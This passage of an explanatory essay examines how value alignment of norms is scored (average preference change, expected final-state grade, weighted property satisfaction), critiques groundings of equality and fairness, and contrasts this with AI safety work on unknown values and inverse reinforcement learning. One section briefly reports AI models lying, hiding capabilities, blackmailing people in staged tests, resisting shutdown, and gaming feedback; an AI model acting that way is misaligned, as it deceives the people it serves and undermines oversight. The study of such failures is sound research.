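# Assumptions behind measuring value alignment as a degree

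## How value alignment is turned into a number

Value alignment means making artificial systems act in accordance with human values. Several research communities use the term for rather different work. One studies multiagent systems, in which human or software agents act in a shared environment, such as bidders on a trading platform or members of an online mutual-aid group. Whoever runs such a platform often did not write the agents and cannot change how they reason. In *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2022) give this as their reason for working on the system's rules instead.

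A norm is a rule that permits or forbids an action, or changes its consequences. A system of agents under explicit norms is called a normative multiagent system. The degree of alignment, or alignment score, is a number, usually between −1 and 1, that measures how far a set of norms moves such a system towards states that rank higher according to some value. A designer could use this score to compare two tax codes by their effect on equality, or have a computer search thousands of codes for the one that scores highest. But someone first has to decide what counts as equality, which situations can arise and how the agents will behave.

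The formal work goes back to a 2019 workshop paper from the Artificial Intelligence Research Institute in Barcelona. Sierra, Osman and colleagues later made it public in *Value alignment* (2021). Montes and Sierra changed the formula, as did Osman and d'Inverno in *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (2024). The research is still active, and *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites both revisions.

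### Norms, values and states

Norms in this literature are prescriptions issued by a designer or central authority, unlike conventions, which are habits that spread through a population without anyone deciding on them. A system may let agents break a norm and risk a penalty, or it may make violation impossible, which is called regimentation. Regimentation is rare in human life but often easy in software, where a platform can refuse a forbidden transaction.

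All three papers draw on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who describes values as general guiding principles that hold across situations. Montes and Sierra give the example of equality, which can mean an effective redistribution of wealth in tax policy and an even split of the chores in a household. A program cannot compute with equality itself, so someone has to choose a concrete function or property of states to represent it in a particular system. This choice is called the grounding of the value. Montes and Sierra also describe the chosen features of the state as proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for what people care about.

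The world is a labelled transition system (S, A, T). S is the set of states, each a full description of a situation, such as how much money every agent has. A is the set of actions. T is the set of transitions, each consisting of a starting state, an action and the resulting state. A path is a sequence of transitions in which each begins where the previous one ended.

Norms act on the transitions between states. In an example from Sierra and colleagues, a person with money x receives a salary and moves to a state with x plus the salary. Under a norm that taxes income at 20%, the same event leads to a state with x plus 0.8 times the salary. The score for a set of norms is the score of the normative world, which is produced by applying those norms to every transition. This world may contain states that the original did not.

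### The average change in preference

Sierra and colleagues begin with a preference function, Prf(s, s′). For a given agent and a given value, it states how much the agent prefers state s′ to state s, on a scale from −1 to 1. A positive number means that s′ is better by the standard of that value, a negative number that it is worse, and zero that the agent is indifferent. The degree of alignment of a norm n with a value v is then

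Algn(n, v) = [ sum of Prf(start, end) over every transition of every path ] ÷ [ total number of transitions in those paths ]

where the paths are all those of the world with norm n in force, and "start" and "end" are the two states that a transition connects. In words, the score is the average change for the better or worse per step. Positive scores count as alignment and negative ones as misalignment. The relative alignment of two norms is the score of one minus the score of the other.

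The score depends on a particular agent's preferences, so two people with different ideas of equality can give the same tax different scores. To get one score for a group or for several values, the designer needs an aggregation function, which combines many scores into one. Sierra and colleagues mention the arithmetic mean as a simple choice that behaves consistently, and leave the general question of how to aggregate to later work.

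Most worlds have far too many paths to list, so the paper proposes Monte Carlo sampling, which draws a number of paths at random, cuts them all to the same length, and averages over them. For simplicity, the paper also treats all transitions as equally probable, which the authors say is untrue of real agents.

The test case is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gains 6 if both cooperate and 3 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gains 9 and the cooperator gains nothing. They play repeatedly, and the state of the world is the pair (x, y) of their accumulated gains.

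The value is equality, and the first of the four definitions that the paper offers for it measures inequality as the gap between the players divided by the larger total, |x − y| / max(x, y). The preference for a new state is the inequality before the round minus the inequality after it:

Prf(s, s′) = |x − y| / max(x, y) − |x′ − y′| / max(x′, y′)

The paper compares three norms: no tax, an incremental tax, and a fixed tax that takes a third of every gain. The incremental tax takes nothing from a gain of 0 or 3, takes 3 from a gain of 6, and takes 5 from a gain of 9. The results below are for one round in which both players already have 10, the first always cooperates, and the second is equally likely to cooperate or defect.

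| | No tax | Incremental tax | Fixed tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| State if the second player cooperates | (16, 16) | (13, 13) | (14, 14) |
| Inequality in that state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State if the second player defects | (10, 19) | (10, 14) | (10, 16) |
| Inequality in that state | 9/19 ≈ 0.47 | 4/14 ≈ 0.29 | 6/16 ≈ 0.38 |
| Score for the round | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.19 |

In the column without tax, the players start level, so inequality before the round is 0. If both cooperate, it stays at 0, and the preference is 0 − 0 = 0. If the second player defects, it rises to 9/19, and the preference is 0 − 9/19, or about −0.47. The average over the two possible paths, each one step long, is (0 − 0.47) / 2, or about −0.24. The same steps give −0.14 for the incremental tax. Its relative alignment over no tax is therefore about 0.09, so on this definition the incremental tax is better aligned with equality.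 All three scores are negative because the players began with equal totals and no round could bring them any closer.

The paper's simulation runs the game for ten rounds and samples 20,000 paths. When the first player always cooperates, the incremental tax again scores highest, but the other two norms tie. A tie is expected if the players start from zero, because a tax of a third then shrinks both totals in the same proportion and leaves the ratio that measures inequality unchanged. In the single round above, the fixed tax made some difference because it did not apply to the 10 that each player already had.

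### The expected score of the final state

Montes and Sierra drop the comparison of neighbouring states. For each value v they define a function f that gives every single state a grade from −1 (the state strongly opposes the value) through 0 (neutral) to 1 (it strongly promotes the value). They then look only at where the system ends up:

Algn(N, v) = E[ f(out(P)) ]

Here N is a normative system, a set of norms with all their numerical settings filled in, such as the tax rate for each income group. P is a path drawn at random from those that N allows, out(P) is the last state of that path, and E is the expected value, the average over all paths weighted by their probability. In practice, one simulates the system many times for a fixed number of steps, grades each final state and takes the mean. Montes and Sierra do this for a simulated society of taxpayers and search automatically for the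 norms that score highest.

The two formulas are closely related when the preference is a difference of grades. The worked example defines equality this way, as the grade of the new state minus the grade of the old one. When these differences are added along a path, each intermediate grade is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is the last state's grade minus the first's. For such a preference, Sierra and colleagues' score for a single path is the net change in grade divided by the number of steps, while Montes and Sierra report the final grade alone. Some of the paper's other definitions of equality cannot be written as a difference of grades, and for those the intermediate grades do not cancel.

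As an alternative to their own choice, Montes and Sierra mention applying f to every state along a path and combining the results, for instance by taking their average or minimum.

### The weighted satisfaction of properties

Osman and d'Inverno observe that one value can mean several things at once, some more important than others. They represent a value as a taxonomy, a diagram that runs from an abstract label at the top to concrete, checkable properties at the bottom. Their example comes from uHelp, an app for finding help with everyday tasks. For a community of single mothers, fairness first meant a balance between the help members asked for and the help they offered. A community that supports older people found this unsuitable because its older members mostly ask for help, so fairness there came to mean dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. The diagram now includes both meanings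 under "fairness", and each community decides how important each property is.

The alignment of an entity e, which may be a person, a community or a normative system, with the taxonomy V is

A(e, V) = [ sum over all properties p of I(p) × sd(e, p) ] ÷ [ number of properties ]

I(p) is the importance of property p, from −1 for a property the community opposes to 1. The term sd(e, p) is the degree, from 0 to 1, to which e's behaviour satisfies p. Osman and d'Inverno give an example with two properties. The first, which ties requests for help to offers of help, has importance 1, and the community satisfies it to degree 0.5. The second, which requires tasks to be spread evenly among volunteers, has importance 0.5 and satisfaction 0.9. The score is (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) / 2 = 0.475. The divisor is the number of properties, 2, rather than the total of the weights, 1.5.

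This formula contains no paths or transitions. Finding sd(e, p) still requires a model of how e behaves, but Osman and d'Inverno leave the choice of model open and assume that sd(e, p) can be found. They allow properties of actions as well as outcomes, so the taxonomy could in principle include a rule such as "lying is never acceptable".

### What the founding paper assumes

Sierra and colleagues state four main assumptions. The first is a cognitive view of values, in which a value is a mental construct that plays a part in an agent's rational behaviour, serves as a standard and refers to desirable goals. The second is a consequentialist view, in which the worth of a value lies in the outcomes of the actions that accord with it. The third is that a society uses norms to promote some behaviour and discourage other behaviour. In the model, norms do this through incentives, by changing what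 an action leads to. The fourth is that the setting is a "socio-cognitive technical system", an online, regulated system that people and software share and that agents can join.

For that system they adopt a further set of postulates from earlier work on the design of online communities:

- The system has two distinct components, a social world and the agents.
- The social world has a fixed ontology, that is, a settled list of the kinds of things and properties it contains.
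- At any moment there is one explicit state of the world, and it is the same for all agents.
- The state changes only through admissible events and through actions that comply with the regulations.

The prisoner's dilemma easily meets these conditions. Its ontology is two running totals, both players face the same pair of numbers, and the only possible event is a round of the game. Osman and d'Inverno are applying their own framework with doctors at a hospital in Barcelona, and it is much less obvious that a hospital has one explicit state that all its staff would agree on.

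According to a footnote in the 2019 paper, "Consequentialism eventually commits to commensurable values". Two values are commensurable if people can use a common measure to rank them or trade one off against the other. The footnote lets the designer choose how to combine values, but assumes that they can be combined.

The mathematics also requires that somebody know what the values are, although the declared list leaves this assumption out. Sierra and colleagues say that preferences must depend on relevant properties of states, such as equal pay for men and women, but they put the general method for deriving those preferences outside the scope of the paper. When they list questions that their model opens up, such as which set of norms is best for a group, they assume that every agent's preferences for every value are already known.

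### What AI safety researchers mean by misalignment

*Measuring Value Alignment* (Barez and Torr, 2023) applies the average-change formula to AI safety to quantify how well AI systems accord with human values. Its version differs slightly because it averages within each path first and then across paths. Barez and Torr give the example of a self-driving car with three states (safe, unsafe and accident). Under the norm "always drive slow", the car stays safe, nothing changes, and the score for safety is 0. Under "drive fast when safe", the preference falls by 0.2 from safe to unsafe and by another 0.4 from unsafe to accident, and the average is about −0.22. The formula ranks the norms as most people would, but the figures 0.2 and 0.4 express a moral judgement, and Barez and Torr supply them without a derivation. They acknowledge that human values are hard to put into mathematics, that their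 formalism ignores uncertainty about preferences, and that nobody has yet tested it empirically.

In AI safety, "misalignment" usually refers to what a system tends to do. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users, specific communities or society as a whole. Examples range from giving false information to resisting shutdown. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes cases of advanced models lying, hiding capabilities and blackmailing people in simulated scenarios, but cautions that many of the most worrying cases come from staged experiments. Misalignment in this sense can also come in degrees. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) says that it would not be surprising if artificial agents were misaligned to some degree under a weak definition, but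 that an argument that they will disempower humanity needs a much stronger definition.

Researchers in this field worry about several distinct ways in which things go wrong, and four of them recur throughout what follows.

The specification problem is the difficulty of writing down an objective that captures what people want. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists failure to specify such an objective as one of two roots of misalignment. An objective that is an imperfect proxy for the intended goal can lead to unintended behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, without making it right more often.

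Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. It is a separate worry from the specification problem because the measure may work well as long as people only observe it. Early evidence in the 2026 safety report suggests that more capable AI systems are more likely to find unwanted behaviours that the feedback process rewards by mistake. A 100% tax in the prisoner's dilemma is a small illustration of Goodhart's law. It would leave the players at (10, 10) whatever they did, for a score of 0, which is higher than any of the three norms in the table, but few people who care about equality would want it.

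Both of these leave open the possibility that someone knows the right objective. The unknown-values problem is that no one, including the designers, can state the relevant human values fully and correctly. Disagreement makes this worse. Models can be trained to take in many viewpoints, but according to the safety report, human disagreement is inevitable, and widely accepted ways of balancing competing views are hard to design.

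Inner alignment concerns whether a trained system pursues its training objective, including in new conditions. It can fail even when the objective is perfect, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains. In a well-known experiment, an agent in a video game received a reward only for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to reach the end of the level, a goal that training could not distinguish from the intended one. This is a toy environment, and in January 2025 *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found little evidence that failures of this type were a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI.

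*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) separates "Defining the system's purpose" from "Assessing if the system works as specified". All three formulas clearly belong to the second category, since they measure how well a system does by a given preference function, grading of states or list of weighted properties. It remains open how much of what AI safety researchers worry about also belongs there. Which of these four problems does a degree of alignment measure, and which must somebody solve before anyone can compute it?

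## Defining a value as a function over states

All three formulas need a grounding, which is the function or property that stands for a value. A person has to write it, so the specification problem comes up before anyone runs a simulation. If the grounding is wrong, the formula still returns a score between −1 and 1, labelled with the value's name.

### Agreed, computable and correct

A grounding is agreed if the people it affects accept it as a statement of what they mean by the value. It is computable if a program can work out its result for any state of the system. It is correct if the states it grades highly are the ones that serve the value better.

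A hospital's staff can agree that patients' dignity matters without having any way to compute it. They can also agree on a grounding for dignity that they can compute, such as the average length of a consultation, and be mistaken, because some patients find long consultations humiliating. A grounding is correct, in a modest sense, if it ranks situations the way the people who hold the value would rank them after looking closely. The problems below arise even in this sense, which does not require philosophers to have settled what dignity is.

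The definitions in the literature require only that the function be computable. Osman and d'Inverno require that a system be able to check each concrete property automatically. Montes and Sierra require a function that grades every state from −1 to 1, and they say their method cannot work with a value until someone supplies that function. Under either requirement, only the function's label connects it to the value.

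The mathematical definition does not guarantee that a grounding f reflects the value it is meant to represent. Reversing the sign of f gives the worst states the best grades, yet −f also assigns every state a number from −1 to 1, so it meets the definition too. The expected value of −f is minus that of f, so every set of norms gets the opposite score and the ranking reverses. No one can tell from the scores alone which function is right, so someone has to compare the grades with what they know about the value.

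Montes and Sierra give this job to the system designer. Following Schwartz, they distinguish an abstract value from the concrete goals that express it in a given context, and both from the purpose that values serve, which is ultimately the survival and cooperation of human groups. They model the goals because, unlike abstract values, goals can be checked against the facts. The purpose hardly applies to software agents, which don't need to survive in an evolutionary sense. Modelling the goals also gives the designer "complete control on the meaning of values", so agents do not have to learn what equality means in each new setting.

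This makes sense for a platform full of agents that other people wrote. The operator does not want each agent to interpret equality in its own way, and an operator who fixes the meaning can also publish it. But "control on the meaning" is ambiguous. If the designer is stipulating that "fairness" is shorthand for a certain function, the grounding cannot be wrong. A high score then shows only that the norms do well on that function. If the designer is claiming that the function captures fairness, the claim can be false even though the designer controls the meaning.

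The tax model in the same paper shows how much these two readings can differ. It has 200 agents, 10 of whom try to evade tax. Montes and Sierra take fairness to mean that evaders should be punished, and they grade a state as twice the share of evaders in the poorest fifth of the population, minus 1. If the authorities catch all ten evaders, recover the tax with a fine, and leave them in the second-poorest fifth, the state gets −1, the worst possible grade. It gets +1 if all ten happen to end up in the poorest fifth without being caught. Montes and Sierra present the model as a toy and say that their results depend on how they understood the values. Still, the best norms they found score 0.93 for "fairness", and a reader who saw only that figure could not guess what it measures.

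### Four definitions of equality

Sierra and colleagues acknowledge that equality means different things to different people and offer four preference functions for it in their taxed prisoner's dilemma. Each is written from the point of view of the first player, whose total is x before the round and x′ after it. The other player's totals are y and y′.

| Short name | What the first player prefers | Prf(s, s′) |
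|---|---|---|
| Equal totals | More equal totals | \|x − y\| / max(x, y) − \|x′ − y′\| / max(x′, y′) |
| Equality without loss | More equal totals, only if the player's own gain is not lower | (1 − \|y′ − x′\| / max(x′, y′)) × (x′ − x) / max(x′, x) |
| Gain without inequality | A higher gain for the player, only if equality is not lower | (x′ − x) / (2 max(x′, x)) − (y′ − y) / (2 max(y′, y)) |
| Own gain | A higher gain for the player, regardless of equality | (x′ − x) / max(x′, x) |

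The next table applies them to the single round from the previous section, in which the first player always cooperates and the second chooses at random. The last column gives the ranking that Sierra and colleagues report for the same behaviour in their ten-round simulation.

| Definition | No tax | Incremental tax | Fixed tax | Reported ranking over ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal totals | −0.24 | −0.14 | −0.19 | Incremental tax best, the other two tie |
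| Equality without loss | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.14 | All three tie |
| Gain without inequality | −0.12 | −0.07 | −0.09 | All three tie |
| Own gain | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.14 | No tax best, then fixed tax, then incremental tax |

The incremental tax is the best of the three norms for equality if equality means equal totals, and the worst if it means a player's own gain. In the single round, the two definitions rank the norms in opposite orders. A player who always cooperates gains only when the other player also cooperates, and then keeps 6 without tax, 4 under the fixed tax and 3 under the incremental tax. The incremental tax also takes the most from a successful defector, which narrows the gap between the players.

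This reversal does not appear for every way of playing. When the second player always cooperates and the first chooses at random, own gain produces a three-way tie, and when both choose at random, the norms tie under all four definitions. But in the case above, the answer to which tax suits equality depends on the definition used.

Own gain is a strange definition of equality because it leaves out the other player's total. The most charitable reading is that Sierra and colleagues are describing a range of attitudes. They call someone who holds the equal-totals definition a strong supporter of equality, and those who hold the two mixed definitions moderate supporters. This may well be an accurate description of how people use the word. But the alignment formula treats all four functions the same way. If the designer used a selfish player's definition of equality, the calculation would return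 "no tax" as the norm best aligned with equality.

A less obvious problem is that the formulas for the mixed definitions do not match their descriptions. Suppose the totals go from (10, 10) to (19, 10). The first player has gained but equality has fallen, so by the description of "gain without inequality" the player should not prefer the new state, but the formula gives 9/38, or about +0.24. If the totals instead go from (10, 10) to (16, 16), the player has gained and equality is unchanged, but the formula gives 0. The formula measures whether the first player's total is growing proportionally faster than the other player's, which is closer to competitiveness than to equality.

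"Equality without loss" is little better. It gives about +0.25 to the same move from (10, 10) to (19, 10), although equality falls. It gives 0 to a move from (19, 10) to (19, 19), which makes the players equal without any loss to the first. Each formula looks like a reasonable first attempt at expressing its sentence, but a couple of test cases show that neither succeeds.

### Making everyone poorer in proportion

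The fixed tax ties with no tax under the equal-totals definition because it leaves the ratio between the players' totals unchanged, even though it costs them money. If they start with nothing and the second cooperates in five of the ten rounds, they finish with 30 and 75 without the tax and 20 and 50 with it, a combined loss of 35. Inequality is 0.6 in both cases.

The tie is exact only if the players start from zero, and they probably did not. Own gain also compares each gain with a running total, so starting from zero would produce a three-way tie there too, because the third equal gain is always a third of the new total, whether each gain is 6, 4 or 3. Sierra and colleagues report a strict ranking for own gain, which suggests that the players began with some money. If each began with 1 and the second again cooperated five times, the equal-totals scores would be −0.0592 without tax, −0.0588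 with the fixed tax and −0.0556 with the incremental tax. The first two are close enough to count as a tie in a simulation.

Redenominating a country's currency does not make the country more or less equal, so a measure of inequality should not change when everyone's money is multiplied by the same number. This is a good reason to base the measure on ratios. The Gini index, a standard statistic of inequality that runs from 0 to 1, has this property. Montes and Sierra define equality as 1 minus twice the Gini index, so their grade would also stay the same if everyone lost half of their wealth. This is a problem because that loss would be real, unlike a change of currency.

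This problem is sharper with the incremental tax. It is the norm that scores best for equality, but for any given pair of moves, it never leaves either player with more than they would have had without tax. The revenue does not go to the poorer player or anyone else in the model.

Derek Parfit named this the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, getting rid of it must be an improvement in at least one respect, even when the better-off lose and nobody gains. In one of Parfit's examples, blinding everyone who can see would then be in one way better, even if it did nothing for people who are already blind. Critics of egalitarianism find it absurd that this could be better in any way.

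Egalitarians can reply that levelling down is better with regard to equality but should still be rejected overall, because equality is not the only thing that matters. Larry Temkin has defended this reply at length. A defender of alignment scores can similarly say that a score for equality judges the tax only on equality, and that a designer who also cares about prosperity should score that too and combine the two. This seems to me a sound defence of the equal-totals definition as a measure of equality in the narrow sense, but it works only if the designer has included the other values, and the 2019 example includes only equality.

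The reply also assumes that people who say they value equality care about the gap itself. Many of them may instead hold what Parfit called the priority view, that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Someone with this view would prefer (16, 16) to (13, 13) and (10, 19) to (10, 14), so they would rank no tax above the incremental tax in both outcomes of the single round. The priority view would give a fifth grounding, and many people would describe it as a commitment to equality.

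### Fairness in uHelp

The fairness example from uHelp starts with real people, unlike the prisoner's dilemma, an invented example in which nobody had to live with the results. In meetings that Osman and d'Inverno describe, single mothers wanted to stop greedy members from constantly asking for help and never offering it. Fairness here means that a member should not ask for more help than she volunteers.

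The printed property that expresses this rule is

p₁: (number of requests) / (number of offers) > 1

To find out how well someone satisfies it, Osman and d'Inverno write R for the ratio of requests to offers and use

sd = (R − 1) / (max R − 1) if R > 1, and sd = R − 1 otherwise

where max R is the largest ratio that the designer allows for. With a maximum of 10, two members would score as follows.

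| Member | Requests | Offers | R | Degree of satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly asks | 10 | 2 | 5 | 4/9 ≈ +0.44 |
| Mostly helps | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | −0.8 |

The formula rewards the behaviour that the mothers wanted to prevent. This is the same reversed grounding described at the beginning of this section, except that here it is accidental.

Osman and d'Inverno almost certainly wrote the ratio the wrong way round. Their general definition of a value taxonomy gives a similar property as an example, and there offers must outnumber requests. They also describe how the property might have evolved. At first the system counts only the times a member was chosen to help, so it stops some willing volunteers from asking for help because nobody ever picks them. This makes sense only if a low count works against a member, but under the printed ratio it would work in her favour.

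The error appears in the 2024 conference paper and remains in the preprint that Osman and d'Inverno revised in February 2026, which prints both formulas unchanged. The sentence explaining the formula contains the same error, with satisfaction rising as the ratio of requests to offers grows. This does not show that the app itself treats its users this way, because the formulas illustrate a framework. The worked example that gives a score of 0.475 assumes the degrees of satisfaction instead of calculating them from members' records.

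Inverting the ratio only partly solves the problem. Dividing offers by requests gives +0.44 to the member who mostly helps and −0.8 to the one who mostly asks, as intended. But a member with five of each gets 0, because the property requires a ratio strictly above 1. In the mothers' own terms, she has done nothing wrong, since she has not asked for more than she gave. The concept is called "balanced give and take", and she is the most balanced of the three, but the formula ranks her below a member who gives five times as much as she takes.

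The mothers were talking about the ratio for individual members, while the worked example uses one ratio for a whole community. Osman and d'Inverno leave open how to get from one to the other. If the engineer adds up all the requests and all the offers, a community where half the members only ask and the other half only offer could have a ratio of exactly 1, the same score as a community where every member gives as much as she takes.

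### Construct validity

Social scientists have long faced this kind of problem, because they cannot observe poverty or political trust directly and have to infer them from things they can count. They call the thing they want to measure a construct, and construct validity is the extent to which a measurement captures it. In *Measurement and Fairness* (2021), Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach argued that computer scientists should hold their own systems to this standard, and that many harms people attribute to unfair systems come from a mismatch between a construct and the numbers used to measure it.

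The idea has since spread to the evaluation of AI models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found recurring weaknesses in how they choose phenomena, tasks and scoring, which undermine the claims people base on them. A grounding is also a measurement, so it should have to pass the same tests.

Jacobs and Wallach divide the evidence for validity into several kinds. The simplest is face validity, which requires only that the measure look plausible. Own gain lacks face validity as a measure of equality between two people, because such a measure has to depend on both of them.

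A measure has content validity if it includes what belongs to the construct and leaves out what does not. Sierra and colleagues ask for something like this when they require preferences to depend on relevant properties. In their example, equal parental leave bears on equality between men and women, but whether engineers earn between €40,000 and €50,000 does not. The designer still has to list the relevant properties, and the formula can be computed just as easily from a wrong list.

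Convergent validity requires a measure to agree with other accepted measures of the same thing. The equal-totals definition does well here, because with two players its ratio always ranks states in the same order as the Gini index. Both depend only on the size of the smaller total relative to the larger, and not on how much money there is, so their agreement doesn't answer the worry about levelling down.

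A measure should also not capture something other than what it is meant to measure, a requirement called discriminant validity. "Gain without inequality" has a problem here, because a player who wanted only to do better than the other would have exactly the same preference function.

The most useful test for a designer may be to try the measure on cases with obvious answers. In uHelp, a designer could invent one member who only takes help and one who mostly gives it, then check which scores higher. The calculation takes a minute and would have exposed the reversed ratio.

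These tests cannot determine what fairness is. Jacobs and Wallach describe fairness as an essentially contested construct, meaning that people disagree about its content and may always disagree. The single mothers and the community that supports older people disagree in this way, and neither group is mistaken. The reversed ratio is a different kind of failure because it does not express anyone's view of fairness, and a validity test can detect it without assuming that either group is right.

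Montes and Sierra's tools for checking results do not replace such tests. One calculates how much each norm contributes to the score, and another calculates how norms that are best for one value perform on a different one. Montes and Sierra hope that designers will reconsider their choices, including the alignment function, after seeing these figures. But both tools use the same groundings as the original score, so a grounding with the wrong sign would give their results the wrong sign too. The tools help only if the designer also judges whether the norms make sense.

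### What stakeholders can inspect and revise

The best defense of these methods is that the grounding doesn't have to be right the first time. Osman and d'Inverno point out that a machine needs only the concrete properties at the bottom of their taxonomy. They keep the abstract concepts above those properties so that people can see how a property relates to the value, argue about it and change it.

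In the paper's uHelp example, the community that supports older people can reject "balanced give and take" without giving up on fairness, because the taxonomy gains another branch. This community gives an even division of work an importance of 0.9 and sets both properties about requests to 0. The mothers then see the enlarged taxonomy, like the new idea, and adopt it alongside their own, with importances of 0.7 and 0.8.

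The taxonomy has the advantage of showing that two communities meant different things by "fairness", which a single function with that label would have hidden. It also lets people update a definition as their circumstances change. Of the three properties a grounding can have, the taxonomy mainly improves agreement.

It does less for correctness, partly because Osman and d'Inverno expect stakeholders to discuss and agree on the abstract concepts while engineers define the properties. The mothers would therefore be approving the words "balanced give and take", but the error is in the ratio that defines the property. Someone who is happy with the words has no particular reason to check the arithmetic and may not have the training to do so.

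A concept can also appear in the diagram without affecting the score. The uHelp taxonomy includes "fair reward", the idea that more demanding tasks deserve more in return, but nobody has yet written a property for it. Osman and d'Inverno say that some concepts may stay abstract for a while, and that a branch without properties cannot be included in the calculation. A community could agree that fair reward is its most important concern and still get a fairness score that excludes it.

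Even so, writing the formula down helps, because anyone who reads it can find the reversed ratio, work out its consequences and propose a correction. This would be much harder if the definition of fairness were spread across the parameters of a trained model. Researchers are also trying to infer values from people's choices, as the title of *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) indicates, but a learned function needs checking against clear cases as much as a handwritten one.

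The taxonomy would help fix more problems if stakeholders saw scored examples as well as concepts. Few of the mothers would want to review a formula with two cases and a normalising constant, but all of them could compare a member who has ten requests and two offers with one who has two requests and ten offers, see that the system rates the first as fairer, and tell the engineers that the ranking is backwards.

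## Who knows the values: designers, learners and uncertainty

In uHelp, comparing two members exposes the reversed ratio only because the mothers already know which of the two is being unfair. Research on norms usually relies on this kind of knowledge. Somebody supplies the values, decides how important each one is, and often decides how far each norm supports it. AI safety researchers tend instead to treat the relevant values as unknown, and ask how to build a system that behaves well even though nobody has managed to write those values down.

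### Values as inputs

*Moral Values in Norm Decision Making* (Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that selects norms for a regulator. The regulator enters the candidate norms, the society's shared moral values, and an ordering of those values. For every norm and every value, the regulator also enters a support rate, from −1 if the norm fully demotes the value to 1 if it fully promotes it. The program converts the ordering into numbers, multiplies them by the support rates and searches for the best compatible set of norms.

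One example is border control at an airport. Letting every passenger cross freely has a rate of 1 for free movement and −1 for safety, and making passengers register their passports has the opposite rates. If the society ranks free movement above safety, the open border scores higher. Someone has to supply the ranking and the four rates before the scores can be calculated, and those inputs largely determine the result.

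In *Value-aligned AI*, a later overview, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar openly assume that "preferences over the moral values will be provided". They treat the system designer as a policy maker who knows the domain well enough to say which norms promote which values. They concede that numerical support rates are hard to find and can bias the selection, so they recommend labels such as "promotes" instead. Labels are easier to supply, but they still have to be correct, and the overview's own airport example has its two labels reversed, so that showing a passport is labelled as promoting free movement.

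A regulator may not know how two values compare, and the 2018 program allows for this. If neither value has others ranked below it, the program gives each a random number between 0 and 1 and ranks the value with the larger number higher. If a regulator could not rank free movement against safety, chance would therefore decide the border policy, and the result would still count as optimal. Serramia and colleagues use the random numbers to avoid ties, which is reasonable if the regulator is indifferent, but much less so if the regulator has yet to find out what the public wants.

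The argument for this approach is that a society should live under its own values, so the society has to supply them, and the algorithm only works out which norms follow from them.

### Values as the unknown

*The Value Learning Problem*, by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts instead from the difficulty of specifying what people intend. Soares adds that a machine intelligent enough to understand those intentions would not necessarily act on them, because it would still pursue the goal it was programmed with. He therefore considers systems that learn what to value from examples that people have labelled, and that ask for help when the examples are ambiguous. For instance, if everyone in the examples of happy people is also smiling, the system can't tell from them whether it should value happiness or smiles.

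In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed three principles for designing AI. A machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, it should initially be uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour. An uncertain machine assigns a probability to each of several possible objectives. It can gain a lot by asking people what they want, which would be useless to a machine with a single fixed objective.

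*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a multiagent paper, cites Russell with approval but restates this second principle as a requirement that machines "know how the preferences are defined".

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalises the idea as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the reward given by the human's reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation, but the robot does not know this function at the start. It has to infer the function from what the human does while both of them are acting. In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes someone's behaviour and infers a reward function that the behaviour appears to maximise.

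This gives the human a reason to teach. Someone showing a robot how to lay a table might begin with the one guest who needs a different glass, because that setting teaches the robot the most, even if starting elsewhere would be quicker. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a human who acts as if alone can do worse than one who takes the robot's learning into account. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues exponentially reduced the computation needed to solve such games and relaxed the original assumption that the human acts rationally.

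Their faster method requires the human to have full information, and the human in the original game also knows the reward. The game therefore models a robot that lacks information its user has. It can cover users who cannot put their values into words, since the robot can learn those values from their actions. The problem of unknown values is broader than this. Someone who has never decided how much privacy to give up for safety has no settled reward to teach, and two users who disagree would teach the robot different things.

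### From one value function to several candidates

Montes and Sierra's score is the expected grade of the final state under a known function f. Suppose instead that the designer has several candidate functions f₁, f₂ and so on, and some evidence D about which is right. The score then becomes

Expected Algn(N) = sum over all candidates k of P(fₖ | D) × E[ fₖ(out(P)) ]

P(fₖ | D) is the probability of candidate k given the evidence. The inner expectation is the old score, calculated as if candidate k were the right one. The outer sum averages these scores, weighting each by its candidate's probability.

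A uHelp operator setting up the app for a new community might think there is a 60% chance that its members understand fairness as balanced give and take, and a 40% chance that they understand it as nobody in need going without help. Norm A lets members ask for help only as often as they have given it. Norm B shares requests evenly among the volunteers. The scores below are invented.

| What fairness means here | Probability | Score of norm A | Score of norm B |
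|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced give and take | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Nobody in need goes without help | 0.4 | −0.9 | 0.4 |
| Expected score | | 0.12 | 0.46 |

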